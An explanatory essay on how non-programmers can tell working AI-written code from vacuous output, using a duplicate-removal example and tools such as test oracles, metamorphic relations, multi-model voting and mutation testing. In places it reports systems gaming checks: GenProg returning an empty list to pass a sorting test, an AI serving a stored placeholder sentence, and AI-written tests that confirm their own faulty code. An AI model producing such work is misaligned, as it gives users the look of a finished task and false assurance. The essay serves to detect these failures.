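# How non-experts can tell AI work that functions from AI work that only looks finished

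## What vacuous work is, and an example to test it on

Vacuous work is output that appears to do a task but doesn't do it. Examples include a program that returns the same stored answer whatever data it receives, and a data analysis whose figures come from made-up inputs. A professional programmer can often see what is missing by reading the file. A novice, meaning someone who must accept or reject work without the skill to produce or read it, can't check it that way and may keep using it for months. Many novices now ask AI systems for programs and analyses. Software testing researchers have spent decades on the closely related problem of how to know that a program's output is right, but many of their methods assume a user who reads code.

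"Vacuous" comes from logic, where a statement is vacuously true if it holds only because nothing ever tests it. "Every request gets a reply" is true of a circuit that can never receive a request. Engineers who check chip designs by mathematical proof encountered this problem early. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes Beer and colleagues at IBM, who found that "typically 20% of formulas" were trivially valid in first verification runs, and that this always pointed to a real problem. *Vacuity in testing* (Ball and Kupferman, 2008) extended the idea from proofs to tests.

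In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) describe a program that should return the largest number in a list but returns 0 for [5, 3, 7]. A proof checker accepts the program because the formal rule it is checked against requires only that the result not be negative. They also used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun a published method for producing proof-checked code on 164 small programming problems. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones contained no statement of what the result had to be. This finding is about the proofs, and many of the programs may still have been correct. The method also never called for such a statement.

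### The mailing list

A club secretary has a mailing list on which some names appear more than once. She asks an AI for a program that removes the repeats, and she gives an example: [Ana, Ben, Ana, Cho, Ben, Dee] should become [Ana, Ben, Cho, Dee].

A program is a series of instructions that turns an input (here, six names) into an output. The secretary's request and her example together form the specification, a statement of what the program should do. Hers is in ordinary words; programmers sometimes write one in a form that a machine can check. A test runs the program on a chosen input and judges what comes out. Sumner, in *An Overview of Software Testing*, a set of lecture slides, breaks a test into an input and an oracle, the oracle being whatever decides whether the observed output is right. In an automatic test the decision usually sits in an assertion, a line that states what must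 be true of the result:

```python
assert remove_repeats(["Ana", "Ben", "Ana", "Cho", "Ben", "Dee"]) == ["Ana", "Ben", "Cho", "Dee"]
```

The test passes if the two sides match and fails if they don't. A test suite is a set of such tests that run together.

Assertions can be vacuous too. The documentation for Jump.CredoChecks, a tool that inspects code in the language Elixir, gives the example of a test asserting that the word "hello" is longer than zero bytes. The test always passes without running any of the application's code.

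Here is a program that does what the secretary wants, in the language Python:

```python
def remove_repeats(names):
    kept = []
    for name in names:
        if name not in kept:
            kept.append(name)
    return kept
```

It starts with an empty list called `kept`, goes through the names in order, adds each name not already in `kept`, and returns the list. The next three programs have the same name and accept the same input.

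```python
# H1: returns the list unchanged
def remove_repeats(names):
    return names

# H2: always returns the stored demo answer
def remove_repeats(names):
    return ["Ana", "Ben", "Cho", "Dee"]

# H3: returns an empty list
def remove_repeats(names):
    return []
```

A secretary who cannot read any of this can still easily check whether the program runs without an error message, and she can try her own example and look at the answer.

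| Version | Output on the demo list | Survives "it runs" | Survives "the demo looks right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real program | Ana, Ben, Cho, Dee | yes | yes |
| H1, unchanged list | Ana, Ben, Ana, Cho, Ben, Dee | yes | no |
| H2, stored answer | Ana, Ben, Cho, Dee | yes | yes |
| H3, empty list | nothing | yes | no |

Checking that the work runs doesn't distinguish any of the versions from the others. The demo catches H1 and H3, but it catches H1 only because the demo list contains repeats and is short enough to read. On the club's full list of four hundred names, an unchanged copy would look much like a cleaned one. H2 passes the demo because the AI could see the secretary's example in the request. A list with different names would expose it at once.

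A real system once produced a solution like H3, even though H3 seems too crude to fool anyone. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, recounts a trial at MIT Lincoln Labs in which GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by random variation and selection, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output numbers were in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. H3 would pass an assertion that no name appears twice for the same reason.

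DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), for which a group at Columbia University built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools, describes a case similar to H2. One application was a journal with a button for an AI summary of the day's entry. The AI had put a placeholder where the access key for the summary service belonged, so the call failed and the user saw a stored sentence, "Today was a good day…". DAPLab did not report how often such failures happened, and the tools date from November 2025, which is old for this field. Small models produce a lot of the crudest kind of vacuous work. In *Decalage* (2026), 27.8% of the functions that four small models wrote under an ordinary prompt were stubs, most of them empty and some with a comment about what "a real implementation" would contain. That percentage does not carry over to frontier models.

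### Bugs, misreadings and security holes

Three other kinds of unsatisfactory work look similar from outside, and the checks that reveal them differ.

A program with a bug does the task but gets part of it wrong. Suppose the real program stopped one name too early and returned [Ana, Ben, Cho]. Dee would miss her newsletter, but the code for removing repeats would all be there. The repair needed is a fair guide to the difference, since fixing a bug means changing a detail, whereas fixing H1, H2 or H3 means writing the program. The distinction is less clear in larger software, where nine features may work and the tenth may be a stub. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), a taxonomy of problems in AI-written code, has a separate category for this, with 50 cases in which the code did not implement all the required functions. It seems most sensible to call only the missing feature vacuous. The AI's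 intent doesn't affect the label, so a stored answer is equally vacuous whether the AI lacked an access key or found an easy way to get past a test.

Work can also be complete and correct for a different reading of the request. "Remove the repeated names" could mean deleting every name that occurs more than once, which would leave [Cho, Dee]. The secretary's example rules that out, but it doesn't show what should happen if the club has two members called Ana. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that people tend to omit what seems obvious to them. In a commercial example from DAPLab, the shop's rule was 10% off the whole order when it came to more than $40, but the AI took 10% off each item priced above $40. Misreadings were common in early models as well. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) classified 20.77% of its faulty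 samples as misreadings. A novice is better placed to catch a misreading than vacuous work, because she knows what she meant, provided that someone shows her a case in which the readings give different results.

Finally, a program can work perfectly and still be insecure. The secretary's tool might run as a web page that cleans the list correctly but leaves every member's address open to strangers. Checking the cleaned lists would not reveal this. The benchmark in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) therefore tests function and security separately. Its task descriptions don't mention security, because the people who make such requests are typically unaware of the risks. Most methods for detecting vacuous work don't help find security flaws, so security needs its own checks.

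### When the AI writes the tests as well

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a language model in a loop. The model takes an action, such as editing a file or running a test, receives the result, and repeats this until it judges the task complete. The system that did the work is therefore also the first to judge whether it is finished.

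Agents now do a large share of all programming. In September 2026, they opened more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Agents also write tests. Milanese and colleagues examined 114,134 accepted pull requests in 391 projects and found that 60.1% of those with agent involvement changed test code, against 59.4% of the others. Within the same project, and for changes of equal size, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher when an agent took part. These are professional projects where developers review incoming changes.

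Many users outside such projects review very little. Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for accepting AI-written code with limited inspection. The practice now includes non-programmers who build applications by conversation on platforms such as Bolt and Replit (Jha et al., 2026, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*). OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers using its agent Codex rose 137-fold among individual customers and 189-fold in organisations between August 2025 and early June 2026. Both started from a low base. The Next Web reported that by June, financial analysts, marketers and other non-developers made up a fifth of Codex's five million weekly users.

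*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind OpenAI's figures, uses an automatic classifier to label people as developers or non-developers by what they mostly ask for, and requests for software count as developer requests. A club secretary who used Codex only to have programs written would therefore count as a developer. The figures show that agents have spread well beyond programmers, but they don't show how many people are commissioning code they can't read.

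Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the agent Claude Code. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Sessions whose users looked like novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, against 28 to 33% for users with intermediate skill or better. "Novice" here means new to the subject matter, so an accountant who has never seen Python but knows exactly which rules her script must enforce rates as an expert. Passing tests can be the evidence for verified success, so a vacuous program with equally vacuous tests could be counted as a success.

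Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*. Developers rarely write tests before they turn to an AI, so the tests arrive with the code. When one system writes both, the tests are no longer independent evidence, because the same misunderstanding or omission can appear in both. An agent that delivered H2 could also deliver the assertion shown earlier, and the report of "1 passed" would be true. The user then has to check that the tests capture what she wanted, as well as checking the code. Wang and colleagues call this "a lateral shift, not reduction" in mental load.

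Wang and colleagues are making an argument and have not measured the load, and their argument is probably too pessimistic for small programs. The secretary cannot follow the loop in the real program, but with a little help she could read an assertion that has six names on one side and four on the other. A translation of that kind reduces her burden. The argument is much stronger for a suite of two hundred tests full of technical set-up, which is closer to what an agent delivers with a full application. Wang and colleagues accept that tests are worth having when people construct them strategically, writing a requirement down once and checking it automatically from then on. But a novice cannot treat a passing test as a second opinion when whoever wrote the code also supplied the test.

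### What a check asks of the user

Every check on AI work requires something from the user, and for a novice, what it requires matters more than how much. Checks have four kinds of requirements, and some checks combine them.

The easiest check is to give the program a list, press the button and see whether an answer appears. It requires access to the program but no judgement, and all four versions of the mailing-list program pass it.

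Another way to check the work is to judge one example. The secretary must know the right answer for a particular input, or work it out by hand, and compare it with the output. This takes seconds with six names, but with a year of sales data it may be the work she wanted to hand over.

She may instead have to state a rule that must hold for every list, not only the one in front of her, such as "no name appears twice" or "nobody disappears from the list altogether". Stating such rules takes no programming, but it does require thinking about all the possible inputs at once, including the odd ones, which many people have never had reason to practise.

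The remaining demand is to interpret a report, such as a count of passed tests, a percentage or a green light. Such reports can mislead even professionals, although interpreting them looks like the easiest of the four demands. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic gate that decided whether new versions of a program could be released. It finished one run in 48 seconds and reported PASS, although one part of the gate had carried out neither of its two checks and another had carried out only six of eight. The gate looked for violations only among the checks that had produced a result, so it didn't count a missing check as a violation. It went on reporting PASS for about two weeks. Jeon's repair made the gate fail whenever checks were missing and print the number of checks it had run beside the number it should have run. The club secretary could compare those two numbers.

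## Theory: where the judgement that an output is right comes from

A count of checks, like the one Jeon added to the release gate, confirms that the checks ran. Whether their results are right depends on the test oracle, the means of judging whether an output is correct, and a good oracle is often harder to get than the program itself. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978, and calls the difficulty of telling a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour the "test oracle problem".

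In a 1982 paper, Elaine Weyuker called some programs "non-testable" because they are "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", so nobody has an answer to compare with the output. An analysis of a year's sales is non-testable for the person who commissions it, and the club's full mailing list is a milder case. Weyuker observed that testers usually manage with partial oracles, which let them reject some wrong outputs without knowing the right one. If the list of four hundred names came back with nine hundred, the secretary would know it was wrong.

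Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. If D is the oracle's verdict on a run a and G is the true verdict, soundness means D(a) ⇒ G(a) and completeness means G(a) ⇒ D(a). The rule "no name appears twice" is complete, since every properly cleaned list satisfies it, but it isn't sound, because it also accepts vacuous work such as H3's empty list.

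### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues sort the research into specified, derived, implicit and human oracles.

A specified oracle compares the output with a formal statement of what the program should do. For the mailing list, the statement could be that every name in the input appears exactly once in the output, in order of first appearance, and that nothing else appears. On a list with new names and some repeats, this oracle would reject H1, H2 and H3. The secretary could write this statement in words with some effort, but a machine can check it only in a formal notation. If an AI translated it, she would have to trust a second text that she can't read.

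With a derived oracle, the verdict comes from other evidence, such as an older version of the program, its documentation or its past runs. If the club has an old program that worked, its output is a good standard for checking the new one's. The secretary has to supply that program and a reason to trust it. Evidence from the new program itself is much weaker. The tool Daikon runs a program many times and infers rules that held on every run, so for H3 it could infer that the output is always empty. Someone then has to reject the incorrect rules. In an experiment that Barr and colleagues cite, people misjudged half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

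Implicit oracles rely on general knowledge, mainly that a crash is nearly always a fault. The secretary doesn't have to supply anything, but all three vacuous programs pass, as they did when the only check was whether the program ran.

That leaves the human oracle, in which the secretary looks at the output and decides whether it is right. Researchers have tried to reduce the effort this takes by giving people fewer, shorter and more readable cases. Barr and colleagues report a study in which people judged automatically generated test strings faster and more accurately when the strings resembled real language. A test list for the secretary should therefore contain names like Ana and Ben, even though random characters might expose more unusual bugs.

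### Comparing with another program or another run

Davis and Weyuker proposed the pseudo-oracle, a second, independently written program for the same task. Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, explain that the second program needs to share only some of the first program's functions. The tester gives both programs the same input and treats any difference in the outputs as a failure.

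The secretary may already have a pseudo-oracle, because common spreadsheet programs have a command for removing duplicates. She could run the full list through both the spreadsheet and the AI's program and compare the results, without knowing the right answer beforehand. H1, H2 and H3 would all fail. If the results differed, she would still have to find out which program was wrong, and it might be neither, since a spreadsheet may treat "ana" and "Ana" as one name where the AI's program keeps both. The larger limitation is that people often commission a program because they have nothing else that does the job.

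A metamorphic relation links the outputs of two related runs of one program, so it can expose an error even when nobody knows the right output for either run. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates eˣ. Few people know the value of eˣ at 0.3 or at −0.3, but the two results must multiply to 1, give or take rounding.

For the mailing list, one such relation is that shuffling the input must not change which names come out. The demo list [Ana, Ben, Ana, Cho, Ben, Dee] can be shuffled into [Dee, Ana, Cho, Ben, Ben, Ana]. The real program returns [Ana, Ben, Cho, Dee] for the demo list and [Dee, Ana, Cho, Ben] for the shuffled one, which are the same four names in a different order. The relation reveals the bug in the program that stops one name too early, because that program returns [Ana, Ben, Cho] for the demo list but all four names for the shuffled one.

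It misses all three vacuous programs. H1 returns the same six names both times, H2 returns its stored four, and H3 returns nothing either time. A program that ignores its input will satisfy any relation that only requires the output to stay the same. To catch H2 and H3, the secretary needs a relation that requires the output to change. For example, adding a new name, Eli, to the end of the list must add Eli to the output and change nothing else. H1 also passes this test, but it fails if the secretary writes the whole list twice in a row and expects the same output as before.

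| Program | Shuffle the list: same names | Add Eli: output gains only Eli | Write the list twice: same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real program | passes | passes | passes |
| Stops one name early | fails | fails | fails |
| H1, unchanged list | passes | passes | fails |
| H2, stored answer | passes | fails | passes |
| H3, empty list | passes | fails | passes |

The secretary can do all of this without reading code or knowing the right answer for the full list. But she has to think of the relations, and Barr and colleagues call automating the discovery of such relations the biggest challenge in the field.

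### Why every oracle is fallible

A program that removed the repeats and then put the names in alphabetical order would pass every check in the table. It would also pass the demo, because Ana, Ben, Cho and Dee are already in alphabetical order. The secretary would find out about the sorting only when her predecessor, who always listed members by joining date, asked why the order had changed.

Kaner argues in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that every oracle is a heuristic, a decision rule that is useful but sometimes wrong. It can miss a fault or raise a false alarm about a program that behaved properly.

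He takes from Doug Hoffman the argument that a test leaves a lot unchecked. A test of 2 + 2 that expects 4 will pass a program that takes ten hours to reach the answer. The tester could add a time limit, but the program might also fill the memory, delete a file or send an unauthorised email, and nobody can list everything that should stay unchanged. The mailing-list program could return a perfect list but overwrite the original. Hoffman concluded that testers should combine several incomplete oracles that check different things. The three relations in the table are a small example of this.

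It is hard to say how well novices would invent such checks, but Kaner's experience teaching software testing isn't encouraging. In exam after exam, he asked students to propose specific oracles for an automated test. Many instead listed memorised general expectations, such as consistency with the product's purpose, even though they had the questions in advance and had been warned not to do this. He blames how he taught the material and gives no figures. Still, these students had taken a course on the subject, unlike the secretary.

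### When one AI supplies the program and the answers

Suppose the secretary gave no example and the AI misread her request in the way that leaves only [Cho, Dee]. If the AI also wrote the test, the test would probably compare [Cho, Dee] with [Cho, Dee] and pass, as would any others built the same way.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one. It sorts them by "source of authority", meaning what someone would cite to defend a verdict. The table applies the paper's seven sources to the mailing list and gives the number of studies that relied mainly on each.

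| Source of authority | What would support a "pass" on the mailing list | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The secretary's written request | 35 |
| Current program or its tests | What the program already does | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | Nothing outside the model | 17 |
| A person | Criteria the secretary gives for this one check | 7 |
| Another program | The spreadsheet's output | 5 |
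| Earlier version | The old program's output | 2 |
| General signs of failure | The program didn't crash | 0 |

Of the 83 studies, 42 needed no specification. That makes their methods easy to apply, since most everyday software has no written specification, but it leaves little to appeal to if someone disputes a verdict. You can't tell from a test's form where its expected result came from. An assertion with six names on one side and four on the other looks the same whether the four came from the secretary's example, from running the program or from a guess. Mughal and Bilal present their ranking of sources as a conceptual claim and did not measure how often each kind of oracle is wrong.

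There is direct evidence, though, that an AI writes worse tests after it has seen faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs for three standard sets of programming tasks and kept faulty ones whose errors were fairly hard to find. Each model then wrote tests both in a continuation of the conversation where the faulty program had appeared and in a fresh session with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests from the continued conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests from the fresh session.

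Neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they ran explained the gap. The fresh-session tests often reached the faulty behaviour less, yet they detected more faults, which suggests that their expected answers were better. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close the gap. Showing the program in a new session harmed the tests about as much as continuing the old one, and once a model could see the program, adding the task description hardly helped. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with a wrong expectation passes on the faulty code, so anyone who rates tests by whether they pass will rate it highly.

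A novice can act on this without technical skill by opening a new conversation, pasting in the original request and asking for tests before showing it the program. This seems to work even for vague requests, since Konstantinou and colleagues found the same advantage on one set of tasks after weakening the descriptions. But the fresh-session tests still missed three quarters of the faults. The five models were mostly small, and the selection of hard faults lowered both figures, so the difference between 14% and 25% is more informative than either number alone.

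A fresh session can't remove a misreading that the model would make every time. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs that control industrial machinery. The model first wrote tests, then wrote the code in a separate session that couldn't see them. Each test that counted towards a program's score had to cite the requirement it came from, but the system checked only that a citation was present, not that it supported the expected answer. Using the tests to choose among five candidate programs, together with automatically repairing code that wouldn't compile, raised the share of working programs from 74.63% to 83.31%. But Chen and colleagues describe the separation as controlling "information flow, not semantic independence", because both sessions use the same model and specification.

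### How independent a second model is

Engineers faced the same question about human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides each output. If the teams' errors are independent, the vote hides most of them. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such errors are independent. Working without communicating, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

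Two programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers don't copy each other, just because some inputs are harder than others or the specification is unclear about them. Eckhardt and Lee developed this point into a theory. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a random half of the hard ones and nowhere else. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%, of inputs. Instead, both fail on a quarter of the hard ones, which is 0.25% of all inputs and a hundred times as many.

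*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. Five agent systems, using many different models and three programming languages, produced 48 programs that passed an entry test. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which can be different. This mistake appeared in all three languages and across several agents.

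Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful in practice. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and any two sound programs could outvote it. The other programs averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, most likely because at least two of their members shared a mistake.

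The choice of model matters more than the wording of the request. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs by twelve models on 224 problems. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests, they would share an average of 6 × 6 ÷ 30, or 1.2, failures by chance. On an average problem, about two thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and the overlap was larger on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value. A vote among three programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have given, compared with only 27% for three programs from the same model. Rewording the request made almost no difference.

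None of the combinations beat the strongest single model, so a novice with access to a much better model may do well to use it before paying for a vote among several. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models of the time, and it is unclear whether progress will make second opinions more valuable. In their data, the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite: more accurate models are more likely to make the same errors, as are models from the same developer. However, that paper counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at which tests the programs failed.

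Using another AI as a judge runs into the same difficulty. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that grading errors stayed correlated across companies and across two kinds of judge. Adding judges therefore helps less than their number suggests, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if two programs give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement also gives a novice something she can judge. If one model's program returns [Cho, Dee] and another's returns [Ana, Ben, Cho, Dee], the secretary can see which list she meant, and she learns that her request was ambiguous. If both return [Cho, Dee] when she meant the longer list, she will notice the mistake only if she looks at the names.

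## Theory: changing or deleting the program to see whether the tests notice

A passing test is weak evidence if it would also have passed on a bad program. A non-expert can't tell from the result alone whether it would have. Mutation analysis checks for this by deliberately damaging copies of the program and running the tests on each one. If every test still passes on a damaged copy, the tests don't check whatever the damage affected.

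### Making mutants and counting the survivors

Jia and Harman (2011), in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the idea to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. In the usual procedure, the program must first pass its own tests. A tool then makes mutants, which are copies with one small change each, such as an "and" turned into an "or". Most tools make these changes by fixed rules, although language models can now write mutants too. The tool runs the tests on every mutant and records it as killed if the tests reveal a difference from the original, or as survived if they don't. The result is a score:

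mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Equivalent mutants always produce the same output as the original, so no test of the output can kill them.

A small change to the real mailing-list program can make it behave like H1 or H3. The line `if name not in kept` makes the program add a name only if the new list doesn't already contain it. Deleting the word "not" makes the program return an empty list, like H3, because the new list starts empty and no name is ever added. If the whole condition is removed, the program adds every name, as H1 does. Turning the program into H2 takes a bigger change, because the working code has to be replaced with a stored answer.

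Suppose the secretary's test suite starts with one weak test, which asks only whether the program returns a list of some kind:

```python
assert isinstance(remove_repeats(["Ana", "Ben", "Ana"]), list)
```

She then adds her demo, followed by a new example in which [Eli, Eli, Fay] must become [Eli, Fay]. The scores below use H1, H2 and H3 as the mutants.

| Test suite | H1, unchanged list | H2, stored answer | H3, empty list | Mutation score |
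|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it a list?" | survives | survives | survives | 0 of 3 |
| The same, plus the demo | killed | survives | killed | 2 of 3 |
| The same, plus [Eli, Eli, Fay] | killed | killed | killed | 3 of 3 |

The real program passes all three suites, so an ordinary test report would show no failures for any of them. The last example alone would have caught all three mutants, because it contains a repeat and uses names the AI had never seen.

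Equivalent mutants make the score harder to interpret. For example, a mutant might go through the mailing list twice instead of once. On the second pass every name is already in the new list, so the output never changes and the mutant always survives. Counting it as a survivor would lower the score even though the tests have no gap. Jia and Harman explain that no tool can identify every equivalent mutant, because there is no general procedure for deciding whether two programs always behave alike. Someone has to inspect the survivors by reading the code.

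The percentage also depends on which changes the tool makes. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (Betka and Wagner, 2021) reports how the same 11,424 tests scored against three sets of mutants of a semiconductor company's software. The score was 85% when the tool deleted the contents of whole functions, 73% with seven types of small change and 70% with 66 types. A novice can't tell whether 73% is a good score without knowing what the tool changed.

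### Small changes and real faults

A mutation score is useful only if tests that catch the faults a tool inserts also catch real ones. The belief that they do rests on two founding assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a faulty program is a few small changes away from a correct one. The coupling effect, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), is that tests good enough to uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too.

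In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980), Budd, DeMillo and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for some restricted kinds of program. One was the decision table, which lists combinations of yes-or-no conditions and the actions to take for each. If every rule in a table leads to a different set of actions, and a few further assumptions hold, tests that kill all the simplest mutants will also expose every other wrong table with the same conditions and actions. The result can fail when two rules lead to the same set of actions. Budd and colleagues constructed two tables with four conditions each and found eight inputs that kill every simple mutant of the first. The second table gives the same results as the first on all eight inputs but a different result on another.

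For ordinary programs, Jia and Harman describe experimental support from Offutt, whose tests designed to kill single-change mutants of a few small programs also killed over 99% of the mutants with two or three changes. That is impressive, but even the mutants with three changes were artificial faults.

Comparisons with real faults have given mixed results. Andrews and colleagues (2005) studied programs with known faults and concluded that generated mutants were similar to real faults, whereas faults that people had planted by hand seemed harder to detect. A larger study by Just and colleagues (2014), *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, used 357 real faults from five applications. It controlled for code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run, because tests that run more code have more chances to catch faults. Tests that detected more mutants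 still tended to detect more real faults, but the experiments also revealed some inherent limitations of mutants.

*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* gives stronger reason for doubt. It compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults, grading each match by how many tests failed and why. Only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and about half of the faults had no strongly coupled mutant.

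A mutation score can be informative even if most mutants resemble nothing a programmer would write, provided that better tests kill more of them. The correlation that Just and colleagues found supports this. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and found that developers who used mutation testing wrote more tests, and that mutants were coupled to high-priority faults from the past. One hypothesis in that paper is that developers use a surviving mutant as a guide to improving their tests in general, so they write more than the minimum needed to kill it. On balance, the evidence supports using mutation scores to compare test suites, but not reading a score of 90% as a 90% chance that the program is right.

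This dispute matters less for vacuous work. The secretary is worried about getting an unchanged list or an empty list, and H1 and H3 produce exactly those, so they don't have to resemble any other fault. If her tests kill both mutants, she knows that the program she received is neither of them, without relying on the coupling effect.

### Deleting a whole function

Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, introduced a much cruder change, now called extreme mutation. Their tool deletes the contents of one function at a time (a named block of code, like `remove_repeats`) and runs the tests that use it. If no test fails, the function is pseudo-tested, meaning the tests run it but don't depend on anything it does.

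One example is a small calculator whose total starts at 0. One function adds a number to the total, and another reports whether the total is even. The only test adds 6 and checks that the total is even. This test runs every line of the program, so coverage is 100%. But deleting the code inside the adding function leaves the total at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes.

Some functions must return a value or the program won't work. For a function that returns a number, the tool makes one mutant that always returns 0 and another that always returns 1. For text, it uses an empty text and the letter "A". The function counts as pseudo-tested only if the tests pass with both mutants, because one of the fixed values might be the right answer.

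A novice can understand a result like "We removed the part that deletes repeated names, and every test still passed" without interpreting a percentage or knowing what a mutant is. Equivalent mutants are also rarer with deletion than with small changes, since removing all of a function's code usually changes what the program does. Deletion is also faster. Betka and Wagner's tool took 13 minutes to delete and test function by function, compared with 37 minutes for the seven types of small change and about four hours for all 66.

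*A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) reports that all the developers consulted agreed that the problems found this way were easy to understand. The researchers, who had never worked on the projects, could also understand them and propose solutions. But everyone involved could read code, and the tool reported the names of functions. A name like `incrementVersion` would mean nothing to the secretary. Someone, most likely an AI, would have to work out which feature each function belongs to, and one feature may depend on dozens of functions. Mistakes in this step would make the simple sentence less reliable.

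Deleting a function's contents can also expose gaps in the tests that small changes miss. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found 63 pseudo-tested functions in which the tests had killed every ordinary mutant. In one of them, a standard tool made 69 small changes, and the tests caught all of them because each change crashed the program. When the researchers removed the function's contents, nothing crashed and no test failed, so a perfect mutation score for that function would have been misleading.

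### How common pseudo-tested code is in human-written software

Pseudo-tested functions are common in professional software, so finding some in AI-written work isn't by itself a sign that the AI cut corners. Niedermayr and colleagues examined 14 open-source Java projects. Niedermayr's dissertation, *Evaluation and Improvement of Automated Software Test Suites* (2019), extended the analysis to 19 projects, and Vera-Pérez and colleagues repeated it on 21 projects with a different tool. *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2024) added 27 projects, most of them chosen at random.

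| Source | Software | Share of the analysed functions that were pseudo-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Niedermayr and colleagues | 14 open-source projects | Mean of 11.41% with unit tests, 35.48% with system tests |
| Niedermayr | 19 open-source projects | Median 10.1%, mean 13.7%, range 1.1% to 42.3% |
| Vera-Pérez and colleagues | 21 open-source projects | 9% of 28,808 functions, range 1% to 46% |
| Betka and Wagner | One company's software | 14% of 2,041 functions |
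| Maton and colleagues | 27 open-source projects | About 8% of 7,163 functions, none in seven projects |

Researchers, including Betka and Wagner, often quote the median of 10.1%, which comes from the dissertation and not from the 2016 paper that introduced the idea. Because it is the median of 19 projects, it is the figure for a single program, ConQAT dotnet, which had 11 pseudo-tested functions. The 2016 paper reported 36.3% for the same program, and the difference is probably because the later analysis included many more functions that return complex data. "About one in ten" is a fair summary of mature Java software, but it is little help in estimating the rate for any particular program.

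The type of test may matter too. A unit test checks one small piece of a program, whereas a system test runs the whole program and compares the result with the expected one, much as a novice would. In the 2016 paper, system tests left about three times as many functions pseudo-tested as unit tests did. The dissertation's evidence for a difference is weaker. The mean share of pseudo-tested functions was 9.9% for unit tests and 20.2% for tests of larger systems, but the medians were almost identical, so a few badly tested programs account for most of the gap.

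Many pseudo-tested functions do important work. Niedermayr sorted all 2,076 he found by purpose, mostly from their names, and assigned 49.5% to the core logic of the application. One function computed a digital fingerprint for a set of texts. Its test computed the fingerprint twice, with the texts in a different order, and checked that the results matched. With the function's contents deleted, both results were empty and therefore equal. This is the same weakness that let H3 pass when the secretary shuffled her list. Another function returned a sorted list of numbers, and its test checked each number in turn. With its contents deleted, the function returned an empty list, so the test had nothing to check and passed.

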